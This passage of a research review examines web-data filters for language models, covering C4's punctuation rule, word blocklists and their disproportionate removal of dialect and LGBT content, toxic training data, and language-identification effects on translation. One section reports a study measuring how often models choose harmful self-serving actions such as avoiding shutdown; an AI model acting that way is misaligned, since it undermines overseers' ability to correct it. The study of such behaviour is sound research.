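Weber and colleagues did not test the punctuation rule alone. Their closest test kept only the C4 rules that act on lines and combined them with some MassiveText rules and a quality classifier. That run averaged 36.4 on the benchmarks, against 36.7 for an otherwise similar run with all the C4 rules. They called the effect on benchmarks negligible, but noted that perplexity was lower with the line rules only. Perplexity on Paloma, a test collection drawn from hundreds of kinds of source, was 52.9 instead of 67.9.

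| Study | Model size | Version of the punctuation rule | Text removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues | 1.71B | Lines | About 30% of tokens | Helped most of any single C4 rule; the others together did better |
| Soldaini and colleagues | 1.2B | Lines or whole documents | 22.73% of characters | Beat the full C4 and the full MassiveText rules |
| Weber and colleagues | 468M | Lines, with C4's other line rules | Not reported | Benchmarks barely changed when the page rules were dropped |

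The test results conflict most on the rest of C4's rules. In the FineWeb test, these rules improved the model more than the punctuation rule did, but in the Dolma test, adding them to the punctuation rule made the model worse. One possible reason is C4's list of banned words, which removes whole pages. Penedo and colleagues do not list it among the C4 rules they tested, while the full set in the Dolma test may have included it.

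In both the Dolma and RedPajama results, however, perplexity is lower with the line or punctuation rule than with all of C4's rules. This makes sense if the test collections contain code and informal writing, which the rules on brackets and banned words would have removed from the training data.

All of these models are small. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that whether filtered data beats unfiltered data depends on model size and training length, so the rankings may not hold for large ones.

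### What the models lose

Most benchmarks in these studies only require the model to rank a fixed set of answers. Weber and colleagues also used CoQA, in which the model reads a passage and answers a series of questions about it in its own words. The score, F1, measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. Their detailed results show a large gap on this test, but they do not discuss it.

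| Training data (468M models) | C4's line rules | CoQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Yes | 3.8 | 32.9 |
| RedPajama-V2, C4 rules | Yes | 5.8 | 32.4 |
| RedPajama-V2, C4 line rules with other filters | Yes | 6.4 | 32.3 |
| FineWeb | All but the punctuation rule, which has a softer substitute | 9.0 | 32.8 |
| RedPajama-V2, MassiveText rules | No | 11.3 | 32.1 |
| RedPajama-V2, unfiltered | No | 12.5 | 31.5 |
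| RefinedWeb | No | 13.2 | 31.6 |

These are seven of the 19 datasets in the comparison. In all, nine had been filtered with C4's line rules or Dolma's punctuation rule, and models trained on them scored between 3.8 and 6.6 on CoQA. Models trained on the other ten scored between 9.0 and 13.2. The gap also appears in the larger models, which scored 22.1 with the C4 rules, 43.7 with the full MassiveText rules and 47.4 with RefinedWeb.

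This is a correlation across models, level 3 on the scale used here, but a strong one. The models share a design and a training recipe, so differences between developers cannot explain it. Two of the datasets come even closer to an ablation, since they start from the same deduplicated snapshot and differ only in whether it was cleaned with the C4 or the MassiveText rules. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the punctuation rule from that of C4's other line rules, such as the three-word minimum. The punctuation rule may matter more, though, because FineWeb uses most of the other C4 rules and still scored better than any dataset with the full set.

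The likely mechanism is the form of the answers. A correct answer in CoQA is often a word or two with no period, and C4's line rules delete lines like that. A model that has rarely seen a question followed by a bare "white" may reply with a whole sentence, which F1 penalizes. If the right answer is one word and the model gives it in a sentence of five, its precision is 1/5 and its recall is 1, so

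F1 = 2 × (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 + 1) = 0.33

The model would then know the answer and still lose two thirds of the credit. Alternatively, the rules may have removed so many interviews, forums and question pages that the model became worse at finding answers. Scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so someone would have to read the models' replies.

CoQA also accounts for most of the difference between the two rule sets in the RedPajama test. The MassiveText rules led the C4 rules by 0.85 points before rounding. The gap on CoQA was 5.5 points, which contributed 0.55 points to that lead because CoQA is one of ten equally weighted benchmarks. Over the other nine, the lead averages 0.3 points. Penedo and colleagues used no benchmark like CoQA, and Soldaini and colleagues turned every task into a choice among given answers, so neither study could have found this problem.

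Perplexity results suggest broader damage. On the 2023 snapshot, the model trained with the C4 rules had a perplexity of 56.9 on Paloma, against 34.5 with the MassiveText rules and 31.1 with no filtering. Compared with the MassiveText rules, the C4 rules raised the loss by 0.5 nats per token, a large increase. But the C4 rules in that run included the bracket and banned-word rules, so the punctuation rule caused only part of the increase, possibly a small part.

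We also can't tell from these averages which kinds of text became harder to predict. Soldaini and colleagues plotted perplexity separately for sources such as Twitter posts, scientific papers and varieties of English. But none of the three studies gives separate results for verse, tables or lists, the kinds of text that most obviously fail the rule.

There is some indirect evidence about headings. Freeburg took five existing models, with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters, and deleted the headings from their input text. This made the prose that followed measurably harder for them to predict, while changing only how a heading was marked made no difference. So trained models use headings as a cue, but only retraining could show whether a model trained without them would lack something.

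### Does HellaSwag favor full sentences?

HellaSwag questions consist of ordinary sentences, so the punctuation rule may raise the score simply by making the training text look more like the test. The rule removes 30% of the tokens, which also gives more weight to the remaining text, most of it sentences. If so, the gain would be real but narrow, and a poor guide to data quality.

None of the three studies tests this explanation directly, and their results only partly fit it. The RedPajama figures offer some support, since the C4 rules raised the HellaSwag score from 31.5 to 32.4 while cutting the CoQA score by more than half. But Soldaini and colleagues found that the punctuation rule also improved perplexity and scores on other benchmarks. In the FineWeb test, C4's other rules raised HellaSwag by more than the punctuation rule did, even though one of them, a rule about curly brackets, does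 not directly select for sentences.

High scores are also possible without the rule. The best HellaSwag result among the 468M models, 33.1, came from a dataset filtered with part of the MassiveText rules and a measure of similarity to Wikipedia. Among the 1.6B models, the one trained on RefinedWeb scored highest, with 55.8.

Among the same 1.6B models, the one trained with the C4 rules scored 53.1 on HellaSwag, and the one trained with the full MassiveText rules scored 47.4. This gap is weak evidence for the punctuation rule, because Weber and colleagues had also filtered the second dataset with a classifier that prefers pages like those cited by Wikipedia. Of the small models trained on 19 different datasets, the three whose data was filtered with that classifier had the lowest HellaSwag scores, between 29.7 and 30.1, so the classifier explains the gap better than the punctuation rule does.

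Researchers could test this directly, with little compute, by training one model with the rule and one without, then scoring both on HellaSwag and on a copy of it rewritten as notes and fragments. If the rule's advantage vanished or reversed on the rewritten copy, the cause of that advantage would be the match between training text and test.

### How later pipelines handle line endings

The punctuation rule tries to remove web clutter indirectly, by dropping lines that lack end punctuation. Filters can also target the clutter directly. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) sets out rules that discard a line if it is mostly capitals, only digits, a single word, or a counter such as "3 likes". In lines of up to ten words, they also cut phrases such as "sign-in", "Read more..." and "items in cart". If the flagged lines contain more than 5% of a document's words, the rules discard the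 whole document. These rules would keep Blake's stanza and the soup ingredients but remove a one-word heading such as "Ingredients". They were developed by manually inspecting pages and need adapting for each language.

Olmo 3, from 2025, follows this approach. The published account of its web cleaning includes no test for final punctuation, though the first Dolma used one. Olmo 3's developers removed lines with too many digits, cut boilerplate phrases, and then dropped documents that had lost too much text. They also dropped documents with fewer than five sentences, or in which at least 20% of the sentences looked suspect, for example because they had many capitalized words. The five-sentence minimum can still exclude a page that contains only a list or a table.

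*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a web dataset of 24 trillion tokens, also lists filter rules with no test of line endings. The rules check every document for length and repetition. Further checks, including one on the share of words without letters, do not apply to pages that a classifier scores above 0.3 for mathematics or code. FineWeb still has the 12% rule, so models that use its 15 trillion tokens are trained on few pages consisting mainly of lines without end punctuation.

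Headings are returning to training data because developers now convert large numbers of PDF files into text with software that marks headings and lists explicitly. Freeburg cut several training sets into windows of equal length and found no such markup in 89% of the windows from C4, compared with 15% of those from the PDF portion of Olmo 3's training data. The punctuation rule only partly explains C4's figure, because Raffel and colleagues started from Common Crawl's plain-text version, which had already lost the HTML that marks headings.

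## Word blocklists and the people and subjects they remove

C4's punctuation rule removes single lines, but its rule against offensive words removes a whole page if it contains any word on a public list of "bad" words, whatever the page's subject or length.

The list comes from the stock image company Shutterstock, whose staff use it to keep words out of the site's automatic search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* gives the test for including a word: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The staff call the choice subjective and invite the public to add words. The entries include slurs but also "sex", which appears in many medical and legal texts. When the list wrongly blocks a word, a Shutterstock user loses only a search suggestion, whereas C4 loses the whole page.

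### Why long pages are at greater risk

Dodge and colleagues released a version of C4 made with every rule except the blocklist, so it is easy to work out what the blocklist removed. Tokens here are words and punctuation marks.

| | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| C4 with the word list | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
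| Removed by the list | 30 million (7.6%) | 42 billion (21%) | 1,400 |

The average removed page is more than three times as long as the average surviving one. Length alone could produce a gap like this, because every extra word is another chance to match the list. If each word has a probability q of being on the list, a page of n words is removed with probability

P(removed) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a 400-word page has a 4% chance of removal, a 5,000-word report 39%, and an 80,000-word novel more than 99.9%. On real pages, banned words cluster. A pornographic page may contain dozens and most other pages none, so the risk rises less steeply with length than these figures suggest.

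In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) applied the same list to two datasets. It removed 21.4% of C4 and 29.3% of the Pile, whose documents are on average 2.4 times as long. Document length and subject matter both contribute to the difference. The Pile's books are its longest documents and contain more profanity and sexual content than its other sources, yet a quality classifier rates them highly.

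### What the audit found

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used a program to sort them into 50 clusters by the words they contained. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care, and some consisted of hate speech.

They then checked which groups the removed pages mentioned, using 22 search patterns for terms of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each term they calculated the pointwise mutual information, which compares the removal rate for pages with that term to the overall rate:

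PMI = log [P(removed | term) / P(removed)]

A score of zero means pages with the term are removed at the average rate. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored highest, above those for race and ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the pages they read were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but the sample is so small that either figure could be off by more than ten percentage points.

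The largest differences were between varieties of English. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model, built from 60 million tweets and US census data, to estimate which of four varieties each text most resembled. They did not try to identify who wrote each text.

| Variety of English | Pages removed by the list | Share of finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
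| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

The list cannot be the main reason that African American English is so rare in C4. If it removed 42% of the pages in that dialect, they would have made up only about 0.11% of C4 without it. Most of the shortage must come from the web crawl, from other cleaning steps such as language identification, which can misclassify dialects, or from the way the model labels pages. Because the model was built from tweets, it may also treat some banned words, such as a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, as signs of African American English, which would raise the measured removal rate.

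Other filters have similar side effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the harm filters those reports describe. The filters reduced harmful text, but they also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even less visible in the data.

Dodge and colleagues predicted that models trained without the removed pages would perform poorly on text by and about minorities. They audited the removed pages but trained no models, so they could not test this prediction.

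### What the list does to a model

The list affected T5's vocabulary, which Raffel and colleagues built mostly from text filtered with the list. Dodge and colleagues report that T5's tokenizer has no single token for "sex" and splits it into "s" and "ex". This is a much milder problem than the missing curly brackets, since T5 can still read and write the word in two pieces.

Longpre and colleagues tested the word list by taking a version of C4 made without it, applying different filters, and training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each result. One filter was the list itself. Others used the Perspective API, a classifier that gives each page a toxicity score from 0 to 1, to remove pages above various thresholds. Another run removed the least toxic pages instead.

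They measured how often each model produced toxic text and how well it could recognize toxic text after fine-tuning on labeled examples. The last two columns show the change relative to the unfiltered model.

| Filter applied to C4 | Text removed | Toxic output | Recognizing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic pages removed | 7.8% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Classifier, above 0.9 | 5.1% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
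| Classifier, above 0.7 | 14.2% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Classifier, above 0.5 | 24.2% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Classifier, above 0.3 | 39.2% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| C4's word list | 21.4% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

The word list cut toxic output by about a quarter. At the 0.7 threshold, the classifier cut it nearly as much while removing a third less text. But the comparison favors the classifier, because the Perspective API both filtered the text and scored the models' output.

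However, filtering made the models worse at recognizing toxicity, which matters if they are to help moderate a website. The losses grew steadily as the classifier filter became stricter, although a loss of 1.8% from a single training run could be partly noise. On the hardest test, a set of hate speech examples designed to fool classifiers, the unfiltered model scored 84.2, the word-list model 81.8 and the most strictly filtered model 75.6. Fine-tuning on labeled examples did not close the gap.

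The classifier filters also hurt question answering on unrelated subjects, by up to 2.7% on average, though Longpre and colleagues note that this may only be because the models had less text to learn from. They published no such result for the word list and no separate results for dialects.

The closest evidence on dialects comes from studies of other ways to make models less toxic. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that detoxification raised perplexity more on African American English, and on text mentioning minorities, than on White-aligned English. According to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found a similar problem. These results make Dodge and colleagues' prediction more plausible, but neither study tested C4's word list.

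### The case for a word list

A word list has advantages over a classifier. It takes almost no computing power and always gives the same answer, whereas a company can change an online classifier without notice. Classifiers also make mistakes. The Perspective API, for example, labels some neutral text as toxic. Anyone can read a list and object to a particular word, and Dodge and colleagues could measure this list's effects so precisely because it was public.

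Leaving web text unfiltered also has drawbacks. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit text in Common Crawl, even after filtering. Dodge and colleagues still advise against word lists, because hateful text often contains no banned word and many uses of banned words are harmless.

Developers can also block websites instead of words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a dataset whose builders identified adult pages with a list of about 3.7 million web addresses, the kind of list schools use to control internet access. This method would not flag a medical page for a single word. But the list includes some social networks because their users may post adult material, so it can flag a great deal of ordinary conversation.

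### Can toxic training text be useful?

Developers now usually follow pretraining with a stage called post-training, which trains the model to be helpful and safe. This matters when deciding what to filter, because a model that starts out more toxic might be easier to correct.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of about a billion parameters. They trained the models on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive content, which made up 0% to 25% of the data. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so the models with more 4chan text also trained for longer, on up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. They trained two models for each mixture.

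They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful output. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse ones. Steering finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the activity away from it as the model writes, without changing the trained model itself. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP).

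| Method | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, C4 only | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the C4 model. With any of the corrections it was less toxic, though only slightly after supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering damaged its general language ability, raising its loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised the loss only to 2.65 and still cut the model's ToxiGen score by two thirds. The benefit from steering was greatest when 4chan made up 10% of the training text and shrank at higher percentages.

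Li and colleagues attribute this to how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than internal dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the rarest patterns overlapped most with others, and the overlap fell when the researchers added more examples. If toxicity works the same way, suppressing it in a model trained on little toxic text also disturbs other concepts. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the larger models' internal activity detected toxic text slightly more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on C4 alone.

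The experiment added 4chan posts rather than restoring the pages that C4's list removed, many of which were about medicine or law. It still shows that removing toxic text before training can make a model harder to correct afterwards. If a model won't be corrected, the results suggest that the cleaner data is better.

### Removing writing about AI

Word lists can target subjects other than sex and insults. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used one to remove writing about AI. They wanted to know whether training a model on many stories and articles about dangerous AI makes it more likely to act dangerously.

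Their filter removed any page that contained any one of certain terms, including "HAL 9000", "OpenAI", "RLHF" (a training method) and "transformer" (the usual design of a language model). It also removed pages that contained both a term for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The two words could be anywhere on the page, so long pages were again more likely to be removed.

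Tice and colleagues tuned the filter to catch all 230 of their labeled examples of writing about hostile AI or similar beings, and accepted many false alarms. It removed 9.3% of the main training text, including pages on software, biology and government. They replaced the removed text by repeating some of the remaining pages, which kept the total amount of training text the same. They consider the filter too crude for training commercial models.

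They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For some models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well (positive examples) or badly (negative examples). Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is harmful but useful to the AI, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. Some questions came from articles and others from textbooks. The last column shows results on the article questions after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

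| Training data | Articles | Textbooks | Articles, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, with positive examples | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, with positive examples | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Unfiltered, with negative examples | 51% | 40% | 21% |

Filtering reduced harmful choices on the article questions by 14 percentage points, while adding positive examples reduced them by 36. After post-training, the reductions were 6 and 25 points. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model's training data almost never described an AI in a high-stakes situation, whereas many of the positive examples describe an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it.

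The comparison favors the positive examples because Tice and colleagues wrote them to match the article questions, with about 2,800 documents per question. The benefit was still large on the textbook questions, for which they wrote no examples, but those questions cover similar dangers. Adding fiction about friendly AI characters instead gave much weaker results. So a small set of closely targeted examples did more than a broad filter, but positive writing about AI in general may not do so.

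It is also unclear which of the removed pages mattered, because the filter took out neutral technical writing along with stories of hostile machines. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, and choosing between two written options is a limited test of how a model would act.

The negative examples made the model slightly worse on the article questions at first, but after post-training it chose the harmful action less often than either the filtered or the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues say this may be the same effect Li and colleagues found with toxic text. When they added the negative examples only near the end of pretraining, however, the model still chose the harmful action 42% of the time after post-training.

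## Language filters and the ability to translate

Language filters, like word lists, remove whole pages. Filters for English training data let some foreign text through, and English models seem to learn from it. The filters also tend to reject pages that mix languages, including pages that give a text alongside its translation. Pages with translations are rare, but small models depend on them for much of their ability to translate.

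### How a page gets its score

Penedo and colleagues kept a page in FineWeb only if a program called fastText gave it a score of at least 0.65 for English. A common version of fastText recognizes 176 languages and, according to *CocoonBench* (2026), was trained on text from Wikipedia, Tatoeba (a collection of example sentences) and SETimes (a collection of Balkan news). The program breaks a page into words and short runs of letters, looks up a list of numbers for each piece, averages the lists, and turns the average into a probability for each language.

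Averaging gives the page a single score, with no record of which parts are in which language. An English article followed by its French translation can score below 0.65 for English even though every sentence is ordinary English or ordinary French.

Thresholds for different tools are hard to compare. C4's threshold of 0.99 may not be much stricter than FineWeb's 0.65, because C4's tool, langdetect, gave more than 90% of pages similar scores in *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024). The study linked pages from 10.3 million websites to their creators' descriptions of themselves and compared four language identifiers. English pages from Asia scored worst with all four, even after allowing for topic and length. In a simulation with an identifier called CLD2, pages from Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to fail as pages from Northern Europe.

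Lucy and colleagues read the low-scoring paragraphs and found two causes for the low scores. Some paragraphs were in English but contained the names of foreign people, products or places. Others were in another language, because the site mixed languages or offered translations.

Short texts score badly because they contain few letter sequences for a language identifier to use, and dialect can lower the scores further. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, tested four identifiers on 20,000 tweets, nearly all in English. They grouped the tweets by length and by whether they resembled African American or White American usage, according to the statistical model that Dodge and colleagues later applied to C4. The table shows the percentage of tweets that each tool recognized as English.

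| Identifier | African American, up to 5 words | White, up to 5 words | African American, over 15 words | White, over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 | 70.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 | 77.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 | 94.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Twitter | 54.0 | 73.7 | 98.5 | 95.1 |

Most web pages are much longer than 15 words, so page filters should make this mistake less often. But a lower threshold would not keep every misjudged text, since langid.py classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) reports that only 13 of 1,500 tweets that identifiers had labeled non-English were clearly in another language.

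In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues found that most of the language, toxicity and quality filters they tested were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American English. They also asked native speakers to read C4 pages that the statistical model had labeled as African American English. The readers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the pages, and many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. C4 therefore probably contains even less African American English than the 0.07% that Dodge and colleagues reported.

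Identification is harder still for datasets in many languages. For *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues had speakers label web text in 109 languages and tested eight language identifiers on it. One of the best, GlotLID, scored 96.5 out of 100 on a standard test of clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it covers. The two tests cover different sets of languages, which may explain part of the gap. Some sentences have no single right answer. *CHALIS* (2026) gives the example "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak.

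Language identifiers also perform poorly on text that switches language within a sentence. *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think* (Burchell, Birch and colleagues, 2024) tested three methods and found none adequate. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026) still lists this as an unsolved problem for current identifiers.

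### Foreign text in English training sets

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, searched six English training sets for text in other languages. They ran fastText on each line of a sample of C4 and all of the other five sets, and counted a line as foreign if it scored above 0.6 for another language. Each set contained between 300,000 and 406 million foreign tokens. Foreign text made up 0.22% of the training data for T5 and 0.78% for RoBERTa, both English models.

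Researchers read 200 of the flagged lines from each set to check the language identifier. In C4, only 3 were entirely in English, while 22 mixed English with another language and 4 contained a translation. In a set of stories, 55 were entirely in English, often snippets of dialogue. The estimate for C4 is therefore fairly sound, but the estimate for the stories is too high.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested the models on other languages. On a test of labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on, T5 beat a deliberately multilingual model in German and Portuguese. The larger version of RoBERTa did better in languages that had more text in its training data, with a rank correlation of 0.67. For T5 the correlation was only 0.13. They attribute the weak correlation to T5's tokenizer, which turns many non-Latin letters into the unknown token, just as it does with curly brackets.

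This is level 3 evidence, a correlation. Languages with more leaked text might be easier for an English model for some other reason, such as grammatical similarity to English, although that generally predicted performance less well than the amount of text. The researchers suggested confirming the effect by retraining on purely English text, but thought such text nearly impossible to produce at this scale.

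### Accidental translations in PaLM's training data

PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from 2022, could translate although its developers had not deliberately included translations in its training data. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for translations that had been included by accident. They divided the training text into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens and found that about 1.4% of the natural-language pieces combined English with one of 44 other languages. By matching sentences with similar meanings, they found more than 30 million translated pairs in 0.34% of the pieces.

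In a sample of 100 bilingual English–French pieces, 20 contained translations and another 20 had related content, such as a summary in the other language. Most of the rest cited foreign names or titles, switched language in conversation, or happened to combine unrelated texts.

The translations were good enough to learn from. Briakou and colleagues trained a separate translation system on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs. It scored 37.3 out of 100 on BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, which compares short word sequences in the output with those in a human translation. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset scored 38.1.

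These counts do not show that PaLM learned to translate from the pairs. Languages with many translated pairs also had a lot of ordinary text (a correlation of 0.94), so either could explain why PaLM translates some languages better than others. Only retraining could separate their effects, and the team did not retrain the full model.

The researchers trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without the translations, replacing the removed text with other bilingual text. They then tested how well the models translated French, German, Italian and Spanish into English with no examples in the prompt. Removing the translations lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's score from 12.5 to 5.1, but the 8-billion-parameter model's score only from 24.0 to 22.2. If this trend continued, accidental translations would matter little at PaLM's size, but two sizes are too few to extrapolate from. Another 8-billion-parameter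 model, trained only on text labeled as English, still scored 17.3. Larger models may be better at using the traces of other languages that filters miss.

### Removing the mixed-language pages

In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Shao, Tang and colleagues ran a more detailed test, though only with small models. For each of three language pairs, they combined 60 billion tokens of English from FineWeb's educational subset with 60 billion tokens of French, German or Spanish from FineWeb2.

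To find mixed pages, they scored each sentence with fastText and averaged the scores, giving longer sentences more weight. If p is the resulting share of English and 1 − p the share of the other language, the page's entropy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero for a page in one language and highest for a page split evenly between languages. The researchers took every page above 0.1 as a candidate, which was about 5% of the corpus. This threshold is low enough that, with natural logarithms, a page exceeds it when just over 2% of its text is in a second language. They then used a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to check the candidates, which confirmed about 2% of the corpus as bilingual, and to sort those pages into three kinds.

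| Kind of bilingual page | Share | Typical sources |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel: a text and its translation | 14% | Thesis abstracts, online dictionaries, Airbnb listings |
| Code-switched: related content in both languages, but no translation | 72% | Pinterest, forums, Amazon reviews |
| Miscellaneous: unrelated content | 14% | Advertisements, menus, error messages |

For each language pair, they trained four models with 1.35 billion parameters on 143 billion tokens each. One was trained on the full text, one on the text without bilingual pages, one with only the parallel pages restored, and one with only the code-switched pages restored. The table gives BLEU scores with five example translations in each prompt.

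| Direction | Full text | No bilingual pages | Parallel restored | Code-switched restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
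| Published average | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

(In the last three columns, the six scores actually average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8, but the pattern is the same.)

Removing the bilingual pages cut the average translation score by 56%. Restoring the parallel pages, about 0.3% of the corpus, recovered most of the loss. Restoring the code-switched pages recovered much less, although there were about five times as many of them. It raised the Spanish and French scores by 3 to 8 points and left the German scores almost unchanged.

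This is unusually clear level 4 evidence. Each version had only one run per language pair, but a loss of 10 to 13 points in all six directions is too large to be noise. Reweighting cannot explain the loss either, because removing 2% of the text gives the rest only about 2% more weight.

Other abilities changed little. HellaSwag accuracy in English was 39.1% with the bilingual pages and 39.4% without them. On XQuAD, adapted so that the passage was in one language and the question and answer in another, the score fell from 30.4 to 27.5. On MLQA, a similar test with the answer in the passage's language, it rose from 21.7 to 23.2.

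Some of this stability is weak evidence, because the models were close to guessing. On ARC, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, German accuracy was 22.9% with the bilingual pages and 24.1% without them, while guessing would give about 25%. HellaSwag and XStoryCloze, where the model picks the right ending to a story, are better evidence. Spanish accuracy on XStoryCloze fell only from 62.3% to 61.6%, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

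### Why translation failed

Shao and colleagues examined 1,000 translations from English into German and found two separate problems.

| Training text | Output in German | BLEU of the German output |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 86.6% | 17.4 |
| No bilingual pages | 43.6% | 7.7 |
| Parallel restored | 89.7% | 17.8 |
| Code-switched restored | 45.2% | 6.2 |

Without bilingual pages, the model produced German less than half the time and mostly repeated the English instead. When it did produce German, the translation was much worse. Either problem alone would have roughly halved the overall score. The drop in translation quality may be smaller than the table suggests, since a caption in the paper gives 18.5 and 25.1 for the comparison instead of 7.7 and 17.4.

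A clearer prompt can sometimes fix the first problem, answering in the wrong language. When Briakou and colleagues asked the full PaLM to translate out of English without examples, it used the right language 69% of the time. Writing each language's name in that language, such as "Français" for French, raised this to 97%, and giving five examples raised it to almost 100%. Shao and colleagues' models already had five examples, so an unclear prompt alone does not explain their failure.

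When the model did produce German, it tended to keep the main point and lose the details. It left out "immediately" when translating "The students should receive a grant immediately", and in another sentence it translated "kids" as "Familie" (family).

To find out why, Shao and colleagues measured how well the models matched the two languages internally. A model represents a text as a list of numbers at each layer, or stage of processing. For 3,000 sentence pairs, they checked how often the list closest to a sentence's list was that of its translation. They did the same for 2,000 word pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct matches at three of the 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23.

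| Layer | Sentences, full text | Sentences, no bilingual pages | Words, full text | Words, no bilingual pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.6 | 55.9 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| 12 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 68.7 | 55.1 |
| 23 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 25.5 | 18.4 |

The model trained without bilingual pages was nearly as good at matching sentences but much worse at matching words. This fits with translations that keep the gist but lose the details, and it may explain why scores on tests of general understanding barely changed. It does not explain why the model so often answered in English. Perhaps a model that has rarely seen an English sentence followed by its German translation has not learned to write the German next.

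### How this differs from an ordinary language filter

Shao and colleagues scored sentences separately and had a large model check the results. This is closer to a strict rule of one language per page than to the page-level filters that most developers use, which the study did not test. FineWeb and FineWeb2 had already passed such filters, so even the full text contained only pages they had let through, though enough translations survived for the models to learn from. No one has measured how many translations the page filters had already removed, or tested whether restoring them would improve translation further. Pages split evenly between two languages seem most at risk of removal, because they may score too low for either.

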